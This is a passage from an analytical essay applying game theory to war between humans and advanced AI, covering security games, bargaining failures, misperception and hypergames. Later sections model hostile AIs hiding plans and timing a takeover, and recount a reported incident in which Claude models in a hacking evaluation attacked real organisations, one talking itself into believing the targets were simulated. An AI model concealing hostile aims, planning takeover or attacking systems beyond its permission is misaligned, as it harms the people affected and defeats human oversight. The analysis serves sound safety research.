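"Perfect opponent" and "worst case" are therefore two different assumptions, and we can rely on them to coincide only in zero-sum games. They also coincide in Salib and Goldstein's basic game between humans and an AGI, where attacking is both the AGI's best action and the one that hurts humans most, so humans would gain if the AGI sometimes failed to attack. In the version with deep economic ties, the AGI's best response to peaceful humans is to leave them alone, which gives humans a payoff of 4,000. If the AGI attacked them by mistake 5% of the time, their average payoff would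 fall by 200.

Errors can also change which plan is best. Suppose the defender could threaten a smaller retaliation, which would lower each side's payoff by 20 but still make attacking a losing move. Against a perfect challenger, the two threats are equally good because the defender never has to carry out either. If the challenger attacks by mistake 5% of the time under both threats, the smaller one lowers the defender's expected payoff by 1 and the larger one lowers it by 5. The larger threat might make the challenger more careful, as in quantal response models, where mistakes that lose more are rarer. But if the challenger still attacked by mistake 5% of the time under the larger threat, that threat would be better only if the mistake rate under the smaller one were above 25%.

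### Planning for a perfect thief

Research on security games has tested these assumptions on people. In a security game, a defender has too few guards to cover all its targets, so it assigns them at random, and an attacker studies the pattern before choosing a target. This is a type of Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. Los Angeles International Airport has used such a model to schedule security staff since 2007. Its algorithm, DOBSS, finds the defender's best plan against an attacker that always picks its best target and breaks ties in the defender's favor.

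A small game in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) helps to show why the assumption about ties matters. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both move at once, the leader plays a, the follower plays c, and the leader gets 2. Suppose the leader instead commits to playing a 66% of the time. The follower now gets 0.66 from c and 0.68 from d, so a perfect follower plays d and the leader gets 3.66. But a follower that carelessly plays c loses only 0.02 and reduces the leader's payoff to 1.66, less than the 2 it would have got without committing. The best plan against a perfect follower leaves the follower almost indifferent between its moves, so a mistake that barely lowers the follower's payoff can greatly lower the leader's.

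Pita and colleagues tested this with a game based on the airport's eight terminals. Three pirates guarded eight doors, and each subject tried to steal treasure from one door without getting caught. Each door had its own reward and penalty for each side. The 218 subjects played 2,960 games and gained or lost 15 cents per point. Before choosing a door, subjects saw either 0, 5 or 20 rounds of the guards' behaviour, or the exact probability of a guard at each door.

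The study compared several ways of placing the guards. DOBSS planned for a perfect thief. MAXIMIN assumed the thief might choose any door and made the pirates' worst result as good as possible. COBRA, the new method, assumed the thief would choose some door within 2.5 points of the one that looked best, and protected against the most harmful of these. It could also allow for anchoring, the tendency to think all doors are about equally well guarded until there is strong evidence that they aren't. The parameter α set the strength of this bias from 0 (none) to 1 (the thief ignores the real pattern).

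The table shows the pirates' results for the first set of payoffs, when subjects knew the exact probabilities.

| Plan | Thief it is designed for | Pirates' payoff if the thief fits the design | Pirates' average payoff against real subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOBSS | Perfect | 0.39 | −2.19 |
| MAXIMIN | Worst case | −1.63 | Between −1.63 and −1 |
| COBRA with α = 0.37 | Imperfect, with some anchoring | −0.30 | −0.33 |

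Planning for a perfect thief gave a worse result than planning for the most harmful one, because the perfect-thief plan, DOBSS, relied on subjects breaking a near-tie in the pirates' favor. Under DOBSS, six of the eight doors were worth about 1.4 points each to the thief, so subjects had almost no reason to prefer one of them. To the pirates, the same six doors ranged from 0.39 down to −4.57 points, and only 12.5% of subjects chose the door worth 0.39.

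One of the four sets of payoffs was zero-sum. For that set, DOBSS, MAXIMIN and COBRA without anchoring all produced the same plan, as the theory predicts.

These results show that planning for a perfect opponent can go badly wrong, but not how often it does. Pita and colleagues deliberately chose three sets of payoffs in which small departures from perfect play would hurt the pirates. In the mildest of the three, DOBSS averaged −1.5 when subjects knew the probabilities, significantly better than every other plan. A COBRA plan with a different α later scored −1.35 there, but the researchers had picked that α after seeing the first results. The results also don't show that COBRA describes people correctly. Pita and colleagues had expected the α of 0.37 to do poorly when subjects knew the exact probabilities, because those subjects should need no allowance for anchoring, but it did very well.

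### Better models of the attacker, or fewer assumptions

COBRA has a sharp cut-off. It guards against any choice within 2.5 points of the best, but puts no limit on the damage a thief can do by making a slightly larger mistake. *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2011) introduced a smoother alternative, BRQR. It computes the best plan against an attacker who follows quantal response, which means the attacker may choose any target but is more likely to choose a better one. Its weakness is that someone has to estimate how error-prone the attacker is.

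In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues (2012) tried to avoid estimating this at all. Their method, MATCH, limits the defender's loss from any mistake by the attacker to a fixed multiple of the attacker's own loss. If the multiple is 1.5 and a thief gives up 2 points by choosing the wrong door, the pirates should lose no more than 3 points as a result. A mistake that loses the attacker almost nothing can do the defender almost no harm, which addresses the problem that ruined the DOBSS plan. They tested MATCH against the older methods with 253 subjects who played 5,956 games online.

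Nguyen, Pita and colleagues report that MATCH, which makes fewer assumptions, at first significantly outperformed quantal response models, even when researchers had a lot of data on the subjects. Modellers then improved their account of how people choose with a new model, SUQR, which keeps the random choice but drops the assumption that attackers weigh targets by expected value. The survey *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes attackers in SUQR as adding up a target's visible features, each with its own weight. These features include how often guards cover the target and how much the attacker would gain from a successful attack.

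Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, tested plans based on SUQR against online workers and security intelligence experts. The experts were more rational, but the SUQR plan still did better against them than a plan for a perfect attacker. It also beat MATCH, a cautious method that models no particular error, but by a smaller margin. In a larger game, the SUQR plan did better than MATCH once the researchers had enough data to fit the model. So a fitted model can be worth having, but its advantage over MATCH is small and depends on data about the attackers.

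### A confused attacker can be worse than a perfect one

In these experiments, part of the defender's loss came from using the wrong plan. In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) show that an attacker's errors can hurt even a defender that knows how error-prone the attacker is and plans accordingly. In their simulations, a defender protects a computer network by placing decoys among the real machines, and an attacker chooses a machine to attack. The game is not zero-sum, because the two sides value the machines differently.

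On a network of eight machines, a defender using its best plan against each attacker scored −48.94 against a perfect one, −51.19 against a moderately error-prone one, and −47.34 against one that chose almost at random. The most harmful attacker can therefore be one that makes some mistakes, rather than a perfect or random one.

Rahman and colleagues also found the problem with ties. On a larger network, the defender's plan against a perfect attacker left five machines equally attractive to attack. Under the usual assumption that the attacker picks the one the defender prefers, the defender's expected payoff was −76.92. Attackers that made random errors spread their attacks over all five, which lowered the payoff to about −77.4. With an older system for scoring the severity of software flaws, the drop was about 17 points, from −63.1 to roughly −80.

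The gain from planning for an imperfect attacker varies a lot. Rahman and colleagues highlight gains of 46% to 175%, but these come from a separate set of tests with varied payoffs. On the larger network with the newer scores, the gain was at most half a point, or less than 1%. The attackers were simulated programs that made a single choice and did not learn.

### When the attacker changes

The main objection to fitting a model to an attacker's errors is that the attacker may stop making them. In the game with the harbour and the depot, suppose the attacker has been choosing the harbour half of the time, more often than it should. The defender could cut its average loss from 20 to 15 by always guarding the harbour. But if the attacker notices and switches to the depot, the loss rises to 30. Exploiting the habit therefore lowers the expected loss only if the defender is more than two-thirds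 sure that the habit will continue. A clever attacker might even choose the harbour too often on purpose, to lure the guard away from the depot.

The pirate experiment contains a more extreme case. Subjects who had not observed the guards chose as if all doors were equally well guarded. With the second set of payoffs, the best response was to permanently guard the three most tempting doors, which gave the pirates an average of 0.70. An attacker who could watch the guards would have gone to an unguarded door that paid 5 points and cost the pirates 10. Under MAXIMIN, no door cost the pirates more than 1.63 on average.

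Defenders can also be wrong about what an attacker wants. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, give the example of NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. Security researchers first took it for ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays, and many organisations responded accordingly. NotPetya's real purpose was destruction, and the mistake delayed an effective response.

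This example also counts against planning for a perfect opponent. A defender must know a perfect opponent's payoffs to predict what it will do, so a plan for a perfect extortionist would have been useless against an attacker that did not want money. DOBSS requires the thief's payoffs as well as the pirates', but MAXIMIN requires only the pirates', so it is the only one of these plans that still works if the thief wants something other than what the pirates assumed.

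The objection is particularly strong for a first confrontation with an advanced AI, since there would be no record of its errors, and its successor might make different ones. But a lack of data is not evidence that the error rate is zero. The defender can look for a plan that does reasonably well across a range of error rates. When Rahman and colleagues tried this, the result was almost the same as that of a plan for one moderate error rate. They also tested the moderate-rate plan against 18 kinds of simulated attacker, most of which made errors of a different kind or size from those it assumed. It beat the plan for a perfect attacker in 12 cases, roughly tied in two and lost in four, all against attackers that favoured a single best target. Those losses were small because the two plans put their decoys on almost the same machines. The pirates who relied on their subjects' ignorance risked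 more, because their plan left five doors open.

### A bound is not a forecast

In both zero-sum and general-sum games, worst-case analysis gives a bound, a result the defender can count on whatever the other side does. With the first set of payoffs, the MAXIMIN plan kept the pirates' average loss to 1.63 or less against any thief, and it required no data about thieves.

A worst-case bound is also the right way to test a defence. If engineers show that a shutdown mechanism works even when an AI does the most harmful thing in its power, it will also work when the AI blunders. But they have to test the most harmful actions, even those that would be foolish for the AI, because a mistake may do more damage than anything a perfectly rational AI would do.

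The bound does not measure how likely war is. In the example of the challenger that attacks by mistake, the defender's worst case is a loss of 100 whether mistakes happen one time in a thousand or one time in five. The average loss is 0.1 at the lower rate and 20 at the higher. To forecast war, we would need to estimate how often mistakes happen.

The bound also does not show what usually causes war. The worst-case challenger attacks because that does the most harm, so a defender that studied only this case might spend all its money on stronger forces. In the example, every war begins with an error, such as a faulty order or a wrong belief that the attacker is ready to win. Better checks on the challenger's orders would prevent some of these wars, but a larger retaliatory force might prevent none.

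If both sides treat the worst case as a forecast, they can cause a war that neither had reason to start. In the game with deep economic ties, peace is worth 4,000 each to humans and the AGI. Leaving the other side alone risks a payoff of 0, while attacking guarantees at least 500. If both follow maximin, they attack and get 500 each. Suppose humans instead estimated that the AGI was 5% likely to attack. They would expect 0.95 × 4,000 = 3,800 from leaving it alone and 0.95 × 2,000 + 0.05 × 500 = 1,925 from attacking, so they would not attack.

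## Misreading the opponent or the situation

In the game with deep economic ties, humans do better to leave the AGI alone unless they think it is more than 80% likely to attack. If the AGI is peaceful but humans think it is 90% likely to attack, they attack it and start a war because of a false belief. This kind of false belief is called a misperception, and it may be about the other side's strength, its aims, its actions (as in a false alarm) or the whole situation.

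A side can be wrong without misperceiving anything. In the earlier example with unknown costs, A thought B was 60% likely to have high costs and demanded 90. If 60% of the rivals A might face really do have high costs, then A has a correct prior, which is the set of probabilities it starts with before learning anything about this particular B. If this B turns out to have low costs and fights, A was unlucky, but its belief was still the best one available.

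Now suppose that only 40% of rivals have high costs, but A still believes 60% do. A demands 90 as before and gets 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 66 on average, less than the 70 it could have had safely. Six in ten of its disputes end in war, whereas none would if its belief were correct. If A makes the opposite mistake, believing that 40% of rivals have high costs when 60% do, it demands 70 and never fights, although demanding 90 would get it more on average.

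We can't tell from a single dispute whether A is well informed or mistaken, because either way A can make the same demand and end up in the same war. We would need to compare the probabilities A assigned with a record of many disputes.

### When both sides expect too much

Misperceptions of strength matter because each side's estimate of the odds determines the least it will accept. In Fearon's model, suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. A thinks it would win with probability 0.75, while B thinks A would win with probability 0.5. A expects 65 from a war, so it demands at least 65. B expects 40, so it concedes at most 60. No deal is possible, although both would prefer many splits to war if they knew the true odds.

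The table shows this case beside some other combinations of beliefs. The true probability is 0.6 throughout.

| A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | A demands at least | B concedes at most | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 50 | 70 | 50–70 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 65 | 60 | None |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 50 | 45 | None |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 40 | 80 | 40–80 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 80 | 100 | 80–100 |

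In general, if A and B put A's chance of winning at p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub>, the bargaining range runs from p<sub>A</sub> − c<sub>A</sub> to p<sub>B</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>, where the costs are again shares of the prize. It is empty when

p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub> > c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>

In the second row, the gap in beliefs is 0.25 and the summed costs are 0.20, so there is no deal. If war cost each side 30, the gap would have to exceed 0.60 to rule out a deal.

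Political scientists call this explanation of war mutual optimism, and the historian Geoffrey Blainey made it famous. The name is slightly misleading, because one side's error can be enough. In the third row, A is exactly right and only B is too confident. The chance of a settlement depends on whether the two estimates conflict, not on how far each is from the truth. In the last row, both sides greatly overestimate A's chances, but their estimates are compatible, so they can still settle, on terms much too generous to A. If each side underrates itself, as in the fourth row, the range of possible settlements is wider than it would be with correct beliefs.

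### Can rational sides both be optimistic?

A rational side should wonder why its opponent is willing to fight. Fey and Ramsay argued in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that this is enough to rule out war caused by mutual optimism between rational sides.

A dice game illustrates the argument. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the higher number wins 1, the lower loses 1, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nobody wins or pays anything. A player who considers only their own roll will play with a 4, 5 or 6, since a 4 beats three of the six numbers and loses to only two. If both reason this way, they play a quarter of the time.

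But Alice can work out that Bob won't play with a 3 or less. If he agrees to play, her 4 can at best tie, so she should decline with a 4. Bob reasons the same way, so each now plays only with a 5 or 6. A 5 can then at best tie, so they decline with a 5 too. That leaves only the 6s, and two 6s tie, which isn't worth the fee. So nobody plays, however good their roll. If we replace the dice with secret reports on the quality of each side's troops, the same reasoning prevents the war.

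The general proof averages over all the situations in which the two sides end up at war. War is public, so both sides know when they are in one of these situations. Each side fights only if it expects at least as much from war as from a settlement, so this must also hold on average across the situations. Because the sides share a prior, they use the same weights in this average. Their average chances of winning therefore add up to 1, and so do their average shares of a settlement. Since war also has costs, they can't both do at least as well by fighting.

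Fey and Ramsay also asked how irrational the sides must be before the result fails. It still holds under some common failings, such as ignoring bad news or drawing no conclusion when no adviser has raised an alarm. It fails if a side rules out the situation it is actually in, and it can fail if errors lead a side to count the same good news twice.

In their example of double counting, country 1 would win a war in one situation and lose in two others. In each losing situation, it thinks it might be in the winning one but rules out the other losing one, so it puts its chance of winning at 60%. Its chance across all three situations is only 43%. Country 2 can't tell the three apart and correctly puts its own chance at 57%. The two estimates add up to 117%, so the countries fight if war would do little enough damage.

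In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar replied by rejecting the premise that either side can always stop a war by choosing to negotiate. Unlike Alice, who can refuse a bet without Bob's consent, a country can't refuse a war on its own. Suppose the prize is worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning it, and war costs each side 25. War is then worth 25 to each. A side offered a settlement of only 20 would rather fight, but in Fey and Ramsay's model it can't, because its opponent can impose the settlement. Peace then follows from the rules of the game, whatever the two sides believe.

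Slantchev and Tarar show that war becomes possible again when a settlement needs both sides' consent. Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and that war would cost each of them 10. A wins a war with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.5 if it is weak. A knows its own strength, but B thinks the two types are equally likely. B makes one final offer, and A accepts at least 70 if it is strong or at least 40 if it is weak. If B offers 70, A always accepts and B keeps 30. If B offers 40, it keeps 60 when A is weak and fights a war worth 10 to it when A is strong, for an average of 35. B therefore offers 40, and half of these disputes end in war. War occurs only if A is strong and B is confident enough that A is weak to risk the low offer, which Slantchev and Tarar count as mutual optimism.

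Fey and Ramsay object that models of this kind end the game once A refuses 40, even though B then knows that A is strong, and B would rather offer 70 than fight. If the two sides had a hotline, B would use it to make the higher offer. Slantchev and Tarar reply that with three or more possible levels of strength, B may still be optimistic after a refusal and make another offer that is too low. They also point out that if B could always reopen talks to prevent an attack, it could keep making worthless offers forever and would never have to concede anything.

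Fey and Ramsay (2011) held to their conclusion in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, arguing that where either side can choose to fight, war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other. The dispute is partly about what "mutual optimism" means. In the example, a strong A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, and B puts A's chance at 0.65 on average. The gap of 0.15 is smaller than the summed costs of 0.20, so their beliefs leave room for a deal, and both sides would rather accept any split that gives A between 70 and 75 than fight. They fight because B gambled on a lower offer. If half of all such opponents are strong, B has not misperceived anything either.

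*Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* (Smith and Stam, 2006) drops the premise of a common prior. It defends a model that Smith and Stam published in 2004, in which two nations start with different priors about who would eventually win a war. A can then know exactly how confident B is without changing its mind, because it doesn't think B's confidence comes from information that A lacks, so the reasoning that stopped Alice and Bob from playing does not apply.

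The weakness of this approach is that different priors could explain almost any war unless we know where the priors come from. Fey and Ramsay make this complaint, but they also prove that rational sides with different priors are equivalent to sides that share a prior but process information badly, so calling such a war rational is largely a matter of taste.

How to prevent a war depends on which premise fails. If two sides disagree because each has secret information, disclosing it can bring their estimates together. If they disagree because they start from different priors, they could share every secret and still disagree, so they would need new evidence that both accept, such as the result of a joint exercise or, at worst, of the first battles. In the example with estimates of 0.75 and 0.5, a deal would become possible if the gap shrank by only 5 points, provided that further fighting still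 cost each side 10.

### Would humans and AI systems agree on who would win?

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, published in *AI & Society* in 2025, argues that humans and AGIs would be unusually likely to disagree about the odds. He first gives seven reasons why the winner would be hard to predict:

- Nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a test into a chance of winning a war.
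- The two sides might fight over information and networks, with little history to learn from.
- Their strengths and weaknesses would be very different. Biological weapons, for example, may do nothing to software.
- Humans and AIs have never fought a war before.
- Researchers have little insight into how AI systems reach their decisions.
- AI systems often behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar settings.
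- They make decisions much faster than humans do.

Goldstein recognises that an unpredictable outcome need not prevent peace. If both sides find the outcome equally hard to predict, they might both put the odds near 50–50, and would then easily reach a deal. He therefore gives three reasons why their estimates would differ: humans and AIs may analyse evidence differently, humans may be overconfident, and each side has an incentive to bluff, which works better when nobody can measure AI capabilities well.

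These three reasons rest on different premises. If humans and AIs analyse evidence differently, they may lack a common prior, or at least one side may process information badly. Goldstein cites Fey and Ramsay's paper but does not answer its theorem, so this reason holds only if one of those premises is true. Bluffing requires no irrationality, since it is an example of Fearon's problem of private information. Overconfidence is a misperception, which is hard to reconcile with Goldstein's statement that his analysis assumes both sides act more or less rationally.

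Overconfidence alone could cause a war. Goldstein suggests that many humans will see AIs as permanently docile and put their own chance of victory at 100%. If the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 10, such humans would expect 90 from a war and concede at most 10. An AI would reject that offer if it thought its own chance of winning was above 20%, so bargaining could fail even if the AI judged the odds accurately.

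However, AIs may not analyse evidence very differently from humans. Developers train today's systems largely on human-written text, and those systems may have picked up human ways of judging evidence along with human biases. That would bring the two sides' estimates closer together, and even a shared bias can leave room for a deal. Goldstein recommends designing AIs to analyse data as humans do, testing AI capabilities better, and running war games that include AI systems.

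*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) raises a similar worry about states. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count planes and missiles, so two rivals could each think they had a good chance of winning. A state might also enter a crisis without knowing that a rival had already compromised its computers. But the paper also notes that AGI could reduce misperception, because it might be less subject to the mental limits and emotions that distort human decisions.

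They also describe a misperception that could help keep the peace. Policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it, but would also be less prepared for an AI that escaped human control.

### Misjudging what the other side wants

Two sides that agree about their relative strength can still misread each other's aims. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis described two ways this can lead to war.

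In Robert Jervis's deterrence model, an aggressive state doubts that its opponent will fight. It takes concessions as a sign of weakness and keeps demanding more until the opponent resists. The usual example is the Munich agreement of 1938, and the remedy is to be firm early. In his spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe, but the weapons that one buys for protection frighten the other. Each knows that its own weapons are defensive and assumes that its rival knows this too, so it takes the rival's arming in response as proof of hostility. The usual example is the period before the First World War, and the remedy is reassurance.

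Threats meant to deter an aggressive state make a frightened one more afraid, and concessions meant to reassure a frightened state encourage an aggressive one. A government therefore can't choose a policy until it has judged its rival's aims. The rival's arms purchases alone may not reveal those aims, since both kinds of state buy weapons.

*Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Andrew Kydd, 1997) models the spiral as a game between rational states that are unsure of each other's aims. Suppose A thinks B is 10% likely to be greedy (it would attack for gain) and 90% likely to want only security. A greedy B always arms. When A sees B arm, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule, which weighs each explanation by how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true. A's new belief therefore depends on how likely A thinks a security-seeking B is to arm out of fear.

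| How often A thinks a security-seeking B would arm | A's belief that B is greedy after seeing it arm |
|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| 10% of the time | 53% |
| 50% of the time | 18% |

The first row shows the error Jervis described. A is so sure of its own innocence that it can't imagine B being afraid of it, so it takes B's weapons as proof of greed. In the last row, A understands that B might well be afraid, so the same weapons hardly alarm it.

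The middle row shows that a spiral doesn't require a misperception. Suppose A will show restraint only if it thinks B is less than 25% likely to be greedy. If security-seeking states really do arm 10% of the time, A is right to be alarmed when B arms, and to arm in response. B, which armed out of fear, now has the same reason to be alarmed by A, even though both want only security and have reasoned correctly from correct priors.

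Rational states can also get out of a spiral. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd argued that a security-seeking state can reassure its rival with a costly signal, a concession that a greedy state would be unwilling to make. This helps only if the rival can interpret the signal correctly. A rival already certain that the other state is greedy will find another explanation for any concession.

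Humans and a misaligned AI might be in a similar position. Rendall and colleagues describe how humans might fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, while the AI expects humans to try to shut it down. Both could then have reason to strike first, even if they would prefer to cooperate. Safety measures may make this worse. If humans build an off-switch purely as a precaution, an AI that doesn't understand their fear could take it as evidence that they intend to use it.

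### Playing different games

The misperceptions so far concern a number or a type within a game that both sides recognise, but sometimes the sides disagree about the game itself. In *Toward a Theory of Hypergames* (1977), Peter Bennett called this a hypergame, which is a set of games, each showing the situation as one player sees it. Players may have different ideas about who is involved, what each can do, and what each wants. In the simplest hypergame, each player thinks its own game is the only one.

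A standard example is the fall of France in 1940. French commanders planned for a main German attack through Belgium or against the fortified Maginot Line, and thought the forests of the Ardennes unsuitable for one. The German army attacked through the Ardennes. The game the French had planned for left out this move, so even a good solution to that game would not have prepared them for it.

The game between humans and an AGI can become a hypergame too. Suppose their economic ties are deep and humans know it, but the AGI hasn't realised how much it depends on human labour. Humans think they are in a Stag Hunt and expect peace, so they leave the AGI alone. The AGI thinks it is in the game without ties, where attacking is best whatever humans do, so it attacks. Humans get 0 and the AGI gets 3,000, when peace would have given each 4,000. This outcome isn't an equilibrium of either game, and it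 surprises both sides, because humans expected peace and the AGI expected humans to attack as well.

A shared mistake can have the opposite effect. If the two sides had no real ties but both believed they had deep ones, they could stay at peace and get 3,000 each, whereas with correct beliefs they would fight and get 1,000 each.

A hypergame differs from ordinary uncertainty because neither side gives any probability to the game the other is playing. Each side has ruled out part of the truth, which is one of the conditions under which Fey and Ramsay's theorem fails. More evidence may not help, since Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. A player that observes something its own game rules out has to replace the game or explain the evidence away.

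### A false premise in a security test

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed a case in which AI systems misperceived their whole situation, based on a false premise that came from humans. The case did not involve a war or even a dispute. Evidence about misperception in wars between AI systems still comes only from simulations, including those in which researchers give language models command of a country in a crisis.

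Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of how well the company's Claude models could hack. In each test, a model had to find a piece of secret information on another computer in a fictional network. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. In fact, the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, and neither company knew they could.

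Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. The incidents involved three organisations and three models, and the models responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

| Model | Runs | Response to evidence that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Recognised in every run that the system was real, but carried on |
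| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided that it was still in a simulation |
| An internal research model | 1 | Treated the target as simulated for most of the run, then concluded that it was real and stopped |

In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It had corrected its belief about what the system was but still wrongly believed it had permission to attack the system.

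Mythos 5 behaved more like a player defending a mistaken belief about which game it is in. Early in the run, it wrote that its plan would be a real and unacceptable attack if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. But a model whose training data ends earlier should expect a later date in the real world too, so the date was poor evidence for a simulation. Its actions affected 15 real systems, and when outside systems began to react, Mythos 5 took the reactions for scripted parts of the test.

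The research model was the newest of the three, and Anthropic notes that the pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding better. It also warns that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. Two of the models had only one run each, so the incidents are very weak evidence of a trend.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and it found no sign that any model was pursuing its own goal. It says a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. The company had also turned off the safeguards it uses on released models, as it normally does when testing a model's capabilities. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026), praised the disclosure but was concerned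 that nobody seemed to be monitoring the tests in real time.

The models had good reason to believe their instructions at first. Security tests often contain realistic details, so a realistic target is only weak evidence that something is wrong. If a model is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and then sees something ten times as likely in the real world than in a simulation, it should raise its estimate that the target is real from 1% to about 9%. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise this to about 50%.

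But a model can think that a target is probably simulated and still have good reason to stop. If finishing the exercise has a value of 5 and attacking a real organisation has a value of −100, the model should stop once the chance that the target is real exceeds 5/105, or about 4.8%. The first clue already raises the chance above that threshold.

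## Attacking too early: errors about one's own readiness

A side can understand its situation and its opponent's aims and still misjudge whether it is ready to win. This is a readiness error. An attack based on this error is premature because it is less likely to succeed than the attacker thinks. In discussions of AI risk, the usual example is a hostile AI that plans to take control from humans and must decide when to act.

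### Three abilities

Whether failed attempts come before a successful one depends on how three abilities develop: defeating humanity, hiding hostile plans, and judging whether an attack would work.

If AI systems learn to judge their chances before they have the motive and the means to attack, a system that isn't ready will know this and wait. If it can also hide its plans, humans may see nothing until an attack that will probably succeed. Similarly, sailors who know they are too few to mutiny may keep quiet until enough others have joined them, so the captain may never see a failed mutiny before the real one. If they can't keep the secret, the captain finds out without a fight. But if AI systems learn to judge their chances last, some will attack while they are still too weak.

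The first attempt could succeed even if all three abilities improved smoothly for years, provided that judgement developed early enough.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, doubted that we would see an AI try to take over and fail. He thought there was only a narrow range of ability between an AI too stupid to do frightening damage and one too smart to fail, and that an AI within that range would probably realise that it could still fail, and wait. But the range is narrow only if an AI has to come close to taking over to frighten people. Many weaker systems could kill people or steal a company's money, and either might frighten the public.

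The opposite view is that an AI's judgement will lag behind its other abilities. titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, points out that forecasting a takeover means predicting how people around the world would respond, and perhaps also whether untested technology would work. An AI could learn much of this only through experiments that might expose it. It could also be superhuman at mathematics but poor at geopolitics. The title refers to a video of an online game in which a player called Leeroy Jenkins charges at the monsters while his team is still planning, and gets them all killed.

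### The lowest of a thousand estimates

titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, illustrates the argument with a simple model. A thousand hostile AIs are secretly preparing to attack. Each needs 10 years to become ready, which might mean an 80% chance of winning. None of them knows this figure, so each makes its own estimate and attacks when that time is up. The estimates are right on average but follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 years, so about two-thirds of them lie between 8 and 12.

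Most of these systems are roughly right, but the one with the lowest estimate attacks first. In titotal's simulations, the first attack came most often after about 3.8 years and never near 10.

We can check this without a simulation. An estimate of 5 years is 2.5 standard deviations below the average, and each system has a 99.38% chance of an estimate higher than that. For there to be no attack by year 5, all 1,000 estimates must be higher, which has a probability of 0.9938<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 0.2%. In general, if N systems make independent estimates with average μ and standard deviation σ, the chance that none has attacked by year t is

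[1 − Φ((t − μ)/σ)]<sup>N</sup>

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z. The average date of the first attack is then

μ − σm<sub>N</sub>

where m<sub>N</sub> is the average of the largest of N such draws. For 1,000 draws it is about 3.24, so the first attack comes on average after 10 − 2 × 3.24 = 3.5 years. This is slightly earlier than titotal's 3.8, which is the most common date, because a few extremely low estimates pull the average down.

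| Hostile systems | Average date of first attack | Chance that it comes in year 10 or later | Chance that it comes at least 4 years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 10.0 | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | Year 8.3 | 12.5% | 7% |
| 10 | Year 6.9 | 0.1% | 21% |
| 100 | Year 5.0 | Almost none | 90% |
| 1,000 | Year 3.5 | Almost none | Almost certain |

A single system is as likely to attack too late as too early. With more systems, the first attack comes too early, even though none of them is optimistic by nature, because the system that most overestimates its readiness moves first. We could predict this even if, as with the efficient agents discussed earlier, nobody could tell whether a particular system was overestimating or underestimating its readiness.

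The model needs several attackers, but not a huge number. With ten, the first to attack is almost never ready. With three, it is ready 12.5% of the time. titotal thought that the first attack from three systems was about as likely to come four or more years early as on time, but the exact chance of it coming that early is 7%. He doubts that there would be as few as three systems, especially if successive versions of an AI model count as different systems.

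An early attack can still succeed, and the model includes no estimate of how often. Suppose a system's chance of winning rises by 8 percentage points a year until it reaches 80% in year 10. An attack after 3.5 years then has a 28% chance of success. If five systems attacked one after another, each with that chance, and humans did not improve their defences, there would be an 81% chance that at least one would win, about the same as for a single attack at full readiness. The argument that early attacks protect humanity therefore holds only if humans respond to the first failure or early attackers are much weaker than this. titotal expects both, and suggests that bad forecasters would also tend to be bad at conquest.

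### When better systems arrive later

In the basic model, all the systems start at once and are equally capable. titotal also simulated a world in which developers release AI models one after another over five years. The time a model actually needs to prepare falls from 10 years for the earliest to 1 year for the latest, while the standard deviation of its estimates of that time falls from 3 years to 1. Over 10,000 runs, the median time of the first attack was 1.7 years from the start, and the median first attacker moved 7.6 years too soon. The best models would be ready by about year 6, but by then a worse one had nearly always revealed the threat by attacking too early.

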